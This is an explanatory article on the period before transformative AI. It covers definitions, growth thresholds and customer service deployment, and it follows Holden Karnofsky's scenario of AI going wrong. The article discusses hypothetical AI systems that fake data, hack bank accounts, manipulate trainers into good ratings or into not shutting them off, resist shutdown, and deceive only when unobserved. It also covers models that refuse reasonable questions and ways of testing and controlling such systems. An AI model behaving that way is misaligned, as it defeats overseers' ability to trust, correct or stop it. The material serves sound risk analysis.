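# The period before transformative AI, when limited AI systems are widely sold and used

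## What the period is and how it is defined

The pre-transformative period is the time when people use AI widely and profitably, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described such a period in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a January 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes. His hypothetical story of AI development going badly starts a few years before "transformative" AI arrives, when companies use AI for "lucrative, useful, but not dramatically world-changing things".

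Karnofsky thought it very hard to predict what these systems would be, harder in some ways than predicting the long-run consequences of AI, so he mostly used one simple example, automated customer service. The systems in it have "pretty narrow capabilities", and he considered them too limited to form ambitious aims of their own. He said this part of the story was close to what was already happening when he wrote it. The next stage begins once AI plays a huge part in scientific research and a single system helps a research team about as much as a top human scientist would.

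A lot hangs on the words "transformative" and "narrow" here, and people use both of them loosely.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky had settled on a meaning for "transformative" years earlier. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed version. AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these descriptions:

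- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for a change of that size.
- AI systems that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earning more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

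The tests for science and for jobs depend on what AI could do. A system would pass the jobs test as soon as it could do the work, even if no worker had yet lost a job. The rough definition is stricter in this respect, because it requires the change to actually happen. Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

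Transformative AI also differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a hypothetical machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress enough to count as transformative, even if it were very bad at most other things people do.

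The size of the change is easy to underestimate. In a later note on the term, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than anything around the Black Death or the two world wars.

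*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes clearer vocabulary by distinguishing three levels. At every level, AI causes change that no motivated group could practically reverse. "Narrowly transformative" AI causes such change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. "Transformative" AI causes it in most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a broad rise in economic productivity is one sign of it. "Radically transformative" AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

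Only the radically transformative level matches Karnofsky's definition, so the pre-transformative period ends when AI reaches that level. By this definition, the period would continue even if AI became as important as electricity and raised productivity in nearly every industry, although Karnofsky's description of the period's AI as "not dramatically world-changing" fits that situation poorly. His customer service example falls clearly at the low end of the period. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also left open whether the levels come in order. If AI could reach the radical level without passing through the lower ones, there might be little warning before the period ends.

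The end of the period is also hard to date. Karnofsky's story counts down to when developers build transformative AI, but the change it causes would come later. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, separates the date of development from the date of deployment and the date when society is different as a result. The group thinks the gaps could be short, partly because people now adopt new technology faster than they used to. Open Philanthropy similarly suggested that by 1810 the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been more or less guaranteed, although most of them had yet to happen. On the definition above, the pre-transformative period lasts until the change arrives, so transformative AI could already exist in its final years, and people living then might not know it.

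### The growth threshold

"Comparable to the Industrial Revolution" is hard to check, so some researchers restate it in terms of economic growth. Davidson (2021) writes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that drives growth of about 20–30% a year in gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described the same idea as the economy doubling every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 years as it does now.

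Output that grows at a yearly rate *g* is multiplied by (1 + *g*) every year, so it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3%, roughly the world's average since 1900, doubling takes 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, it takes 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Output after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
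| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Davidson illustrates the top rate with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. If growth were ten times faster, electrification would take seven years. The threshold concerns the rate of growth, so a large total increase is not enough to meet it. Eighty years of 3% growth multiplies output more than tenfold and enormously changes how people live, but 3% is far below the threshold.

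Davidson argues that the supply of people limits how much machines can add to output. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise output. Another billion would raise it by less, and by the tenth billion there would be hardly anyone left to use them. AI systems that could do any work a person can do with a laptop would remove this limit, because more machines would also mean more workers. AI could also come up with ideas for better AI, which would produce still more ideas. Davidson thinks this requires AI that can replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge research and starting businesses. The supply of people would still limit what a customer service system could add, however good it was.

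Other authors use different thresholds. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive when real gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output by a quarter and it then grew by 30%, the world would still be slightly poorer than before. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "transformative" to a scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a much lower threshold from the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal: total factor productivity, meaning output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, has to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average.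 If productivity had been growing by 1% a year, 3% would be enough.

Very capable AI might not bring growth of 20%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI only by ability, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans, and suggests that growth could then approach the pace at which the world accumulates computing power, historically 20–30% a year. RAND, an American research institute, simulated economies in which AI only assists people and economies in which AI can replace them completely. Annual growth differed between the two by an average of 3.8 percentage points, far less than the 17 needed to get from 3% to 20%. Much depends on whether the things AI does can substitute for the things it doesn't do. Korinek and colleagues assume that they mostly can't, so the remaining human and physical tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

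The growth test can also miss the end of the period. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. In that case, growth data would never show that the period had ended. A milder version of the same problem arises with Karnofsky's surveillance and weapons test, since a government could use AI to entrench its power permanently without making anyone richer.

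Of the ways to define the threshold, economic growth is the easiest to look up, and by that measure the world isn't close. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund projected world growth of 3.1% for 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*. The Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping growth near 3%. AI is evidently large enough to affect the world economy, but the growth rate is still ordinary.

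### Three meanings of "narrow"

A narrow system does a limited range of tasks. The limit can come from quite different places, though, and it matters which one.

Some systems are narrow because their developers built them for one task. A chess program evaluates chess positions, and no instruction can make it answer an email, because no part of the program handles email.

Other limited systems are general models that a business has deployed in one role. A shop might take a language model that can also write software and translate Finnish, and begin every conversation with an instruction to discuss only the shop's products. To customers, this looks just like a system built for the purpose, but the model still has its other abilities. Someone can widen the role in an afternoon by rewriting the instruction or connecting the model to more tools, and a customer who finds the right wording may get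 around the instruction without permission.

Other systems are narrow because they are reliable on only some tasks. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* describes AI as very strong on some tasks that people struggle with, such as predicting how proteins fold, and surprisingly weak on some that people find easy, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The strawberry example is dated, but the unevenness matters because an employer may give such a model a broad job and find that only part of the work is safe to leave to it. This kind of narrowness can shrink with the next model, even if nobody set out to broaden the job.

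Karnofsky's customer service systems, which learn mainly from transcripts of past customer service, are closest to the kind built for one task. This makes his claim about their limits fairly easy to accept. The claim is less obvious for a general model used in customer service, because the model may be able to do more than the job requires.

### Training a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine these probabilities. The parameters start out random, so the output is random at first. Developers gather and clean an enormous body of text, run it through the model, and adjust the parameters so that whatever actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, such as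 a half-written contract, a computer program or a complaint to an airline. Predicting such varied text takes a lot of information about grammar, facts and code, which is why one model can do so many different things.

A model fresh from this stage continues text, which doesn't always help the user. Given a customer's question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. So developers train it further on examples of good answers, a step called fine-tuning. They also use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model produces several answers to the same question, people rate them, and the developers adjust the parameters to favour the higher-rated ones. Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and use it for most of the scoring.

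The customer service systems in Cold Takes follow this pattern, with transcripts of successful past conversations as the text and customers' satisfaction ratings as the score. The ratings reflect only what customers could see, so a customer may give a top rating to a confident but false answer about refunds, which makes the system slightly more likely to give confident, false answers.

Developers can also score a much longer piece of work, such as a task done by an agent, a system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction between them. A programming agent might open some files, edit them and run the program's tests, then receive a single score for whether the tests passed. Unlike a score for one reply to a customer, this score leads reinforcement learning to favour the whole sequence of steps that led to a pass, including early steps that were useful only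 because of what came later.

Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as a set of rules, and developers learn little about why the model behaves as it does from looking at its parameters. Businesses that use a finished model usually don't change its parameters and instead guide it with written instructions.

### Three questions for each case

Whether a real system fits Karnofsky's description depends on three things.

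1. **What does the system do, and what does it fail to do?** The failures help to show where its limits come from. A model that makes a mess of unusual requests has a reliability problem, while one that could handle them and has instructions to refuse is narrow only in its role.

2. **What changed in output, cost and jobs?** "Lucrative" and "not dramatically world-changing" are claims about firms and economies, and test scores can't settle either of them. A company may halve the cost of answering a customer and leave no visible trace in national statistics, and a system that amazes its users may still lose money.

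3. **Who sets the system's goals, and how far ahead does its training reward it for acting?** A customer service model answers a question that the customer chose, and the rating arrives minutes later. An agent with instructions to run a business at a profit for a year has to choose most of its intermediate goals for itself, and it may have learned from tasks where the score came only after hundreds of steps. Karnofsky had systems like the customer service model in mind when he dismissed the idea of ambitious aims, so his claim is on weaker ground wherever people sell and use agents of the other kind.

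## Karnofsky's scenario and the argument that early systems lack ambitious aims

Karnofsky's remark about customer service comes near the start of a story that ends with AI systems running civilization and people having no say in it. He wrote the story to help readers picture how things could go wrong, made most of his arguments in other posts, and thought it very unlikely that the details would match the future. He assumed that people prepare very little for the risks. He also assumed that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the one he was writing in, an approach he calls nearcasting.

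The later parts of Karnofsky's story help explain the early claim, because the systems in them have what he thought customer service systems lacked.

### The stages of the scenario

In the scenario on Cold Takes, companies at first make money from limited AI systems that already cause trouble. A customer service system might give false information about a product, tell a customer how to do something dangerous, say something vile when a user goads it, or refuse to answer reasonable questions. Refusals can be a side effect of fixing the other problems, because when developers penalize a model heavily for false and harmful answers, it can easily avoid the penalty by refusing.

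Developers respond by looking for situations that bring out the bad behavior, penalizing it and reinforcing better answers. As far as anyone can tell, this works. Some people conclude that the market has solved the safety problem, since a company needs its system to be safe in order to sell it. Karnofsky isn't reassured, because this training removes the bad behavior that people notice, which may not be all of it.

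AI systems then begin to work alongside scientists. They write papers about AI almost by themselves and do much of the chip design at companies like Intel, so each generation of AI helps produce a better one. They also help with safety research, including research on how to interpret what happens inside a model, but safety research gets far less money and attention and falls behind.

At some point companies try much more open-ended assignments, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones or finding a new way to make money in the markets. The results are mixed, so the companies train the systems further and reinforce whatever performed better. The problems are now different. One system fakes data to make a new algorithm look good, and people use the algorithm for a while before they discover that it improves nothing. Another makes money by breaking into bank accounts. Others form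 relationships with their trainers and manipulate them into giving good ratings or refusing to shut the systems off.

Developers respond to all this much as they did to the rude chatbots, by training against whatever they catch, but Karnofsky thinks the same fix now has a worse effect. A system that can predict when people will uncover a theft could respond to the penalties by stealing only when nobody will ever find out. The number of known incidents falls whether systems stop stealing or only avoid getting caught. Since someone might discover a theft long afterwards and penalize it then, the training also favors looking further and further ahead, and the surest way to avoid all future penalties is to leave people unable to impose any.

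In Karnofsky's scenario, companies then deploy AI throughout the economy and the armed forces. The incidents become more alarming and many people call for a halt, but humans still lose control. He thought events could also move faster, with fewer warnings.

Karnofsky hedged his claim about the early stage. He wrote that early systems "often" have narrow capabilities, that customer service systems are "mostly" language models that learn from transcripts, and that the dynamics that produce ambitious aims "don't necessarily apply" to them. So an agent with a broad job in 2026 doesn't refute his claim, though he said very little about what such exceptions would be like.

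Karnofsky also joined two ideas when he called it silly to imagine these systems forming ambitious aims and trying to defeat humanity. A system could pick up a large aim that nobody intended and still have no hope of defeating anyone. The idea of AI trying to defeat humanity could therefore stay silly for years after the possibility of ambitious aims had become a serious question.

### What counts as an aim

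Karnofsky chose the word "aim" because "goal" and "motivation" can sound as if AI systems resent people or long to dominate them. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, he explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At each turn, Deep Blue calculates what each possible move could lead to and how it might fit into a plan several moves long. The more likely a plan is to end in checkmate, the more likely Deep Blue is to make its moves. Karnofsky means only this when he says that Deep Blue aims for checkmate, and it doesn't require Deep Blue to want anything.

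He then imagines an assistant that can use a web browser and make limited payments from its user's bank account. The user asks it to buy a great television for a great price. Its moves are the commands it sends to the browser, and it picks the ones that fit into a plan ending with a good, cheap television. Karnofsky adds that it might be more correct to say the plan ends with something slightly different, such as a high satisfaction score from the user. Most of the time nobody could tell which of these the assistant was planning for, because buying a good television is a good way to get a high score. But the assistant could also get a high score for a bad television if it could hide the flaws.

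The assistant has many more moves available than Deep Blue. It can email a seller and lie about a rival offer, or write code that exploits a security hole in a shop's website. Karnofsky's point is that the assistant could deceive people without malice, because deception can help it get a television just as sacrificing a bishop can help Deep Blue reach checkmate. He doesn't claim that such an assistant would be likely to behave this way, and he expects that its maker would notice and stop it.

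A narrow system can have an aim. Deep Blue only played chess, but it had a clearer aim than almost any other machine. It was harmless because checkmate is a limited aim and it could pursue it only by moving chess pieces. An ambitious aim is large and open-ended, so more power and resources would almost always help achieve it. Karnofsky gives sitting in a chair for five minutes and winning the world chess championship fair and square as examples of aims that aren't ambitious. Controlling the world wouldn't help anyone sit in a chair, and using that control to win at chess would be cheating. Buying a television is closer to these examples than to an ambitious aim, because the task ends when the television arrives.

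It is hard to say whether a customer service model has an aim at all. It could be described as aiming for satisfied customers, or as a big collection of habits that happen to satisfy them. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that AI could end human control of the future. Grace calls systems "weak pseudo-agents" if they make some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules about where to move its body in each situation. The rules could keep a house tidy, but the robot wouldn't discover a strange new method of tidying, and it might be useless in an unfamiliar house.

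Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning at the time produced something more like this robot than like a single-minded pursuer of goals. A model that has learned from transcripts how good staff reply to angry messages, and replies similarly, seems to fit her description pretty well.

### Conditions for ambitious aims

Karnofsky explains at length how he thinks ambitious aims would arise in more powerful systems, though he never lists what customer service systems lack. His explanation implies five conditions for such aims to arise.

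Karnofsky's scenario requires developers to train the system on open-ended tasks and reward it for results. He imagines one team using AI to handle planning, hiring and marketing for a very successful snack company. A rival team then pushes its own AI to do better, with more addictive snacks and more effective advertising. The job has no natural end, because a competitor can always improve on the last result. He thinks such training pushes systems to work out whatever it takes to reach an outcome rather than repeat a fixed procedure.

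The system also needs freedom to choose its methods. If developers reward only the end result, they reinforce any method that achieves it, including some they would have forbidden if they had thought of them. A system that has to follow a script has much less room to find such methods.

Long-range planning matters because gaining power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit. Grace gives the example of a timed game of chess, in which a player who cares most about winning the current game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in playing better. She adds that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems that do.

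The system also needs some grasp of how its overseers judge it. Karnofsky compares two rules that a system might learn from ratings. One is to answer honestly and accurately, and the other is to work out what the judge will believe and say that. Suppose the judge is right about 95 questions in 100. A system that always answers correctly gets 95 good ratings, while a system that always says what the judge believes gets 100. Training for high ratings therefore gives the second system a small but persistent advantage. Developers could bring in a panel to check the judge, but if the panel is wrong about one question in 100, a system that says what the panel believes still gets 100 good ratings, compared with 99 for a system that answers correctly.

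One objection is that honesty is much simpler to learn than manipulation and performs almost as well. Karnofsky replies that honesty isn't so simple on open-ended questions that involve values and judgment, and that a capable enough system would gain from learning the more complicated rule. Similarly, people who want good reviews from their bosses learn how their bosses judge them. The reply depends heavily on how capable the system is, and Karnofsky says he is assuming extremely advanced systems.

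It is also hard to infer the aims of a system that can model its overseers. Whatever its aims are, behaving well during training could be the best way to stay in use and achieve them. In that case, good behavior would be compatible with nearly any ambitious aim.

Finally, a system must have a real chance of gaining power. Karnofsky knows many people who want to make lots of money, and controlling the world would help them do it, but as far as he can tell none of them is trying, because one person among billions has no such option. He also thinks that some people would refuse on moral grounds, and he doubts that training would reliably give AI systems the same scruples. A system could have an ambitious aim without any chance of acting on it, as a prisoner can, but it will get into the habit of gathering money or access only if doing so sometimes helped it during training.

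Karnofsky also describes how modest aims could give way to ambitious ones without anyone intending it. In his scenario, a system has the unintended aim of doubling its computing power. It works well so that its owners keep using it until it has an opportunity to do this. Once it succeeds, working well no longer serves its aim, so its performance drops and the owners replace it. After many such replacements, the systems still in use are the ones whose aims are hardest to satisfy, and eventually power over people would help achieve those aims. But every system in this scenario already works well as a means to something else, which takes planning and some understanding of what the owners want. The process could therefore hardly begin with a system that only imitates transcripts.

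### Checking the customer service model

The table compares the customer service model with the television assistant and with the system that has to design a best-selling car.

| Condition | Customer service model | Television assistant | Car designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for results on open-ended tasks | Hardly any: it imitates past replies and gets a rating for each conversation | A reward for a result, but the task has an end | Yes, and a rival can always do better |
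| Freedom over means | It chooses its words | It can browse, send emails, write code and pay | It can choose among designs, suppliers and sales methods |
| Long-range planning | A few replies ahead | Perhaps several days | Years |
| Model of its overseers | Some sense of what pleases customers | Some sense of what the user will accept | A good grasp of how managers and buyers judge a car |
| Chance of gaining power | Practically none | A little money | Possibly a large budget and many contacts |

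The customer service model clearly falls short on four of the five. Training on transcripts rewards it for writing like past staff. The ratings do reward a result, but only a small one, and a rating given today can't reward an action whose benefits come next week. Training would reward longer-term results if the company based it on whether customers renewed their contracts a year later. Even if the model sought power, it could do little except send messages to customers asking about their parcels.

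An AI model's picture of its overseers is the awkward case, because customers are the judges and their ratings push the model towards pleasing them. However, a model can learn to please its judges without representing them as judges. A commenter on Karnofsky's post gave the example of a model that learns to build websites from the ratings of people who all have ordinary screens. Its pages break on large screens, but the raters don't notice, so the model keeps producing broken pages. It has no need to distinguish "they liked the page" from "they missed the fault", and it does nothing to hide the fault. Similarly, a model that gives confident, false answers about refunds is probably doing so because customers rewarded those answers, not because it is following a plan that depends on keeping customers from learning the truth.

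Karnofsky seems right about the system he described. It still helps to ask why the system is harmless, because a lack of ability, training pressure or opportunity can each produce the same polite behavior.

A system that can't plan or predict people well enough to pursue anything large lacks ability, and that can change as soon as the company installs a better model. A system might have the ability but lack training pressure, because nothing in its training rewarded large aims. That changes when developers start to reward it for longer and more open-ended work. A system that can only send text to customers lacks opportunity until somebody connects it to the payment system.

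The system in Karnofsky's example lacks ability, training pressure and opportunity all at once, which is why "silly" sounds right. A general model in the same role may well be able to plan, and the pressures on it came from its developer's training, perhaps on long programming tasks that had nothing to do with the shop. The shop controls only the opportunity. The owner therefore can't rule out ambitious aims just by pointing to the job the model does, though this training doesn't show that the model has such aims, since passing a program's tests is a limited result too.

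Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Karnofsky's, gave a shorter list in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI could be an existential risk, which focused on systems with three properties. Advanced capability means they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means they make and carry out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model represents reasonably accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

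Deep Blue has advanced capability only at chess, which brings no power, and its plans involve only the chessboard, not people. A customer service model has none of the three properties, except perhaps faint traces of planning. Carlsmith's list describes a finished system, so it leaves out training, which he covers elsewhere in his argument. One of the six premises that Cold Takes quotes from that argument is that building an aligned system, meaning one that does what people intend, will be much harder than building a misaligned one that still looks attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith's properties are probably more useful for judging a product already on sale, while the training conditions are better for predicting what the next product will be like.

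### Whether useful AI has to become more like an agent

If useful AI could stay like the customer service model forever, the later stages of Karnofsky's scenario might never come. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that AI could provide even very advanced abilities as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits, and people could combine them to do more or less anything. Even the work of improving AI could be divided among many such services, so no single system would need broad aims of its own.

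The standard reply is that competition favors agents. The writer Gwern Branwen had made this argument in 2016, against earlier proposals to build AI only as a tool. If a person has to approve every step, that person is the slowest part of the process, so a firm that lets its AI act directly will outpace one that doesn't. Branwen also thought that agents would learn better, because a system that chooses its own experiments and data can seek the information it lacks. On this view, firms could build Drexler's services but would find it hard to keep using them once a rival had switched to agents.

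Grace accepts that there are incentives to build agents, but doubts that they favor very high levels of agency. An agent saves its user from having to decide how to reach an objective, but it also causes more damage if the objective is slightly wrong, and some of that damage falls on the user. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects the market to produce a middling level of agency, though probably one higher than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

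She also thinks the advantage of agents may be smaller than it looks, since they compete with people who have good tools. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022. She expects agents to keep an advantage in quick work with many small decisions, where stopping to consult a tool takes too long, whereas the delay hardly matters for a large, one-off decision.

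Grace argues convincingly against the idea that selling agents must lead to systems that try to control everything. She describes a future in which some AI systems try to make Walmart as profitable as possible by planning and forecasting much as a good executive would, and never attempt anything outlandish. Her argument gives less reason to hope that the systems on sale will stay as limited as Karnofsky's example, because many systems with only middling agency would still have more freedom and longer plans than a customer service model. Branwen seems right that much commercial work rewards speed, and companies already sell agents for some of it.

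### Building the limits in

Companies might still be able to use capable systems while controlling what they can do. The reader who came up with the website example pressed Karnofsky on this, and their exchange shows fairly clearly where they disagreed.

The reader thought that developers could prevent most of the failures in the scenario by fixing the structure of the system in advance. To stop the AI from faking data about a new algorithm, for example, a developer could have one model write the algorithm and an ordinary program run it on test cases and insert the results into the write-up. The model that writes the text would then have no way to alter the numbers. A trading system could similarly use one model to predict prices, separate code to choose trades within the user's risk tolerance, and a simple bot to place the orders, none of which would need the ability to hack a bank.

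More generally, the reader proposed separating planning from execution. A system proposes a plan, and a person decides whether it is carried out. If the plan for making money is to break into somebody's account, the user can reject it and ask for a legal one.

Another commenter objected that people were already using ChatGPT as a programmer, a therapist and a storyteller, so developers couldn't count on a system having only the abilities its job required. Karnofsky saw some hope in the reader's measures, but he worried that separate planning, reliable measurements and independent checks would be more complicated than giving an AI a browser and telling it what to do, and probably slower. While AI is unreliable, companies will use the checks anyway, because the results would otherwise be too poor to use. As AI gets more reliable, companies will be more tempted to drop the checks.

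If Karnofsky is right, companies will be most careful in the pre-transformative period, when the systems are least able to do serious harm. This care would also be a poor guide to how the companies will behave later, since much of it comes from having to catch ordinary mistakes.

The reader wasn't convinced, and thought people would notice most failures, because a bank that loses money calls the police and companies face lawsuits. Karnofsky answered with examples of people whose misconduct stays hidden for a long time, such as programmers who cut corners and officials who plot a coup. The reader thought a coup was very different from a bug. Plotters have to know that their superiors would stop them, and they have to keep the plan secret. The reader didn't expect human ratings to produce that kind of foresight by accident, at least in the systems of the time.

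So the disagreement was about whether systems will come to understand their own situation as people give them harder work. Karnofsky expected that they will, because such understanding is useful for ambitious tasks. If the training methods of 2023 couldn't produce it, he thought, developers would probably switch to methods that could. His argument seems plausible for an agent that has to run a business, but much less so for a system that answers questions about refunds, because knowing how its developers might retrain it wouldn't help it answer them.

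### Why good behavior at this stage is weak evidence

Years of good behavior by early AI systems may be weaker evidence about later systems than a similar record would be for most products. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* contrasts AI with cars, where a test crash shows fairly well what would happen in a real crash. Brakes that are going to fail will probably fail on an empty road too. Karnofsky gives several reasons why testing might not work this well for AI.

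He names one of them after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had been doping throughout his career. Similarly, developers might catch their AI systems deceiving people, change the training, and catch fewer of them afterwards. This could happen because the systems had become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch them, so that they deceived only when it was safe.

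The lab mice problem is that limited systems can't show the behavior that matters. Karnofsky wrote that the AI of the time wasn't advanced enough to deceive and manipulate people in the relevant way, so studying it was like studying human medicine using only mice. The problem applies best to customer service systems. A model that can't plan a deception will pass any test for planned deception, and its developers will learn nothing about a model that can. The problem eases as systems become more capable, and by 2026 agents had done enough things their developers never intended that researchers had real cases to study.

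Limited opportunity also makes it hard to judge an AI system's aims. In Shakespeare's play, King Lear's two elder daughters flatter him until he hands over his kingdom, then show their contempt. An AI system that has never had any power is like the daughters before he gives it up, so its behavior may not show what it would do with power. Karnofsky compares this problem with the case of Volkswagen, whose engines switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on the road and by examining the device that produced the false readings. Nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to take over to see what it does, and its inner workings may be too obscure to examine. Better methods for reading those workings would help a lot, because he thinks they would be quite a bit harder for a system to disguise than its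 behavior.

How much good behavior should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was in either case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that later systems will be dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. To update on the good behavior of early systems, they multiply the odds by

P(good behavior if later systems are dangerous) / P(good behavior if they are safe).

If early systems are too limited to misbehave in the relevant way, both probabilities might be 95%. The ratio is then 1, and the estimate stays at 20%. If early systems would have shown signs of a dangerous future about half the time, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and the estimate falls to roughly 12%. These invented numbers illustrate that good behavior is reassuring only to the extent that early systems could have misbehaved in the relevant way.

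The same reasoning applies to bad behavior. A chatbot can insult a customer or invent a refund policy without having any aim, and it would probably do so whether or not later systems turn out to be dangerous. Treating such blunders as early signs of AI takeover is much the same mistake as being reassured by polite chatbots.

### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky was much less sure of the later stages than a summary might suggest. After the story, he concedes in Cold Takes that misaligned AI could turn out to be "pretty much a non-issue", and that the case for worrying about it isn't "anywhere near watertight". Trial and error with careful feedback might produce systems that behave as a person would want if that person knew everything the system knows. He thought that details of the training, too specific for his general argument to cover, could decide the matter.

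Karnofsky was more doubtful about the step from unintended aims to ambitious ones than about the rest of his argument. He found the reasons for it fairly convincing, but thought that more detailed discussions tended not to settle the question. Some writers, including Yudkowsky, use mathematical theorems to argue that a sufficiently intelligent system must be maximizing something. Karnofsky suspected that this idea contained something important, but nobody had yet persuaded him of a precise version. His estimate that disaster is more likely than not also depends on large assumptions, including that developers build extremely powerful systems by trial and error and take no specific countermeasures.

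These doubts don't weaken what Karnofsky wrote about the early stage. If ambitious aims are hard to produce even in very powerful systems, a customer service model is even less likely to have them. The order of events in his story is a bigger problem. He has AI matching top scientists in usefulness before companies start to give it open-ended assignments, but companies don't have to wait. They can tell a mediocre agent to run a business, give it a bank account and train it on the profits. The agent would then have the training pressure and the opportunity well before it could do much with them, while AI was still far from transformative. Early attempts at deception would probably be clumsy, and people would catch many of them. Karnofsky's worry would then apply to how developers responded, because training against only the attempts they had caught could teach the agent to deceive them better.

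## Customer service

Companies have automated a lot of customer service since Karnofsky chose it as his example of what limited AI would do. They usually do it slightly differently than he imagined, by adapting a general language model with instructions, documents and a few tools rather than training a model on years of service transcripts.

### How a deployed system works

An ordinary program sits between the customer and the model. Each time the customer writes, the program sends the model the conversation so far, the company's instructions and a list of tools the model may ask to use. Often it also searches the company's help pages and adds relevant passages, so that the model can answer from the current refund rules rather than from what it learned in training. The model then writes either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the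 tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI customer service agents in an imaginary online shop and airline. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent has to find her account and open the order. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. The agent has to work out that the return would refund her $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64, tell her both figures, and get her consent. It then has to file the return with the right order number, item number and payment method.

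The shop's agent has 15 tools, only seven of which can change the database. Another hands the conversation to a person.

Software enforces some of the rules regardless of what the model writes. For example, the tool returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't on the customer's account. Other rules appear only in the instructions, so they hold only if the model follows them. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership level and cabin, but the agent enters the number of bags to charge for, and no check stops it from entering the wrong number.

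Yao and colleagues tested how much the rules mattered by deleting them. The success rate of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, fell from 33% to 11% at the airline, but only from 61% to 57% at the shop. In the shop, the model had apparently relied mostly on common sense, which works well unless a company has a rule that nobody would guess.

### AI help for human agents

Some of the best evidence on productivity comes from a system that left people in charge of the conversation. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its technical support agents an assistant based on a GPT model. The sample had 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare how agents' work changed after they got it with how it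 changed among agents who didn't have it yet. If a new product made everyone's calls harder, for example, it would affect both groups and so wouldn't distort the comparison.

*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the most skilled gained little, possibly because the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. Customers' messages also became more positive, and fewer agents quit.

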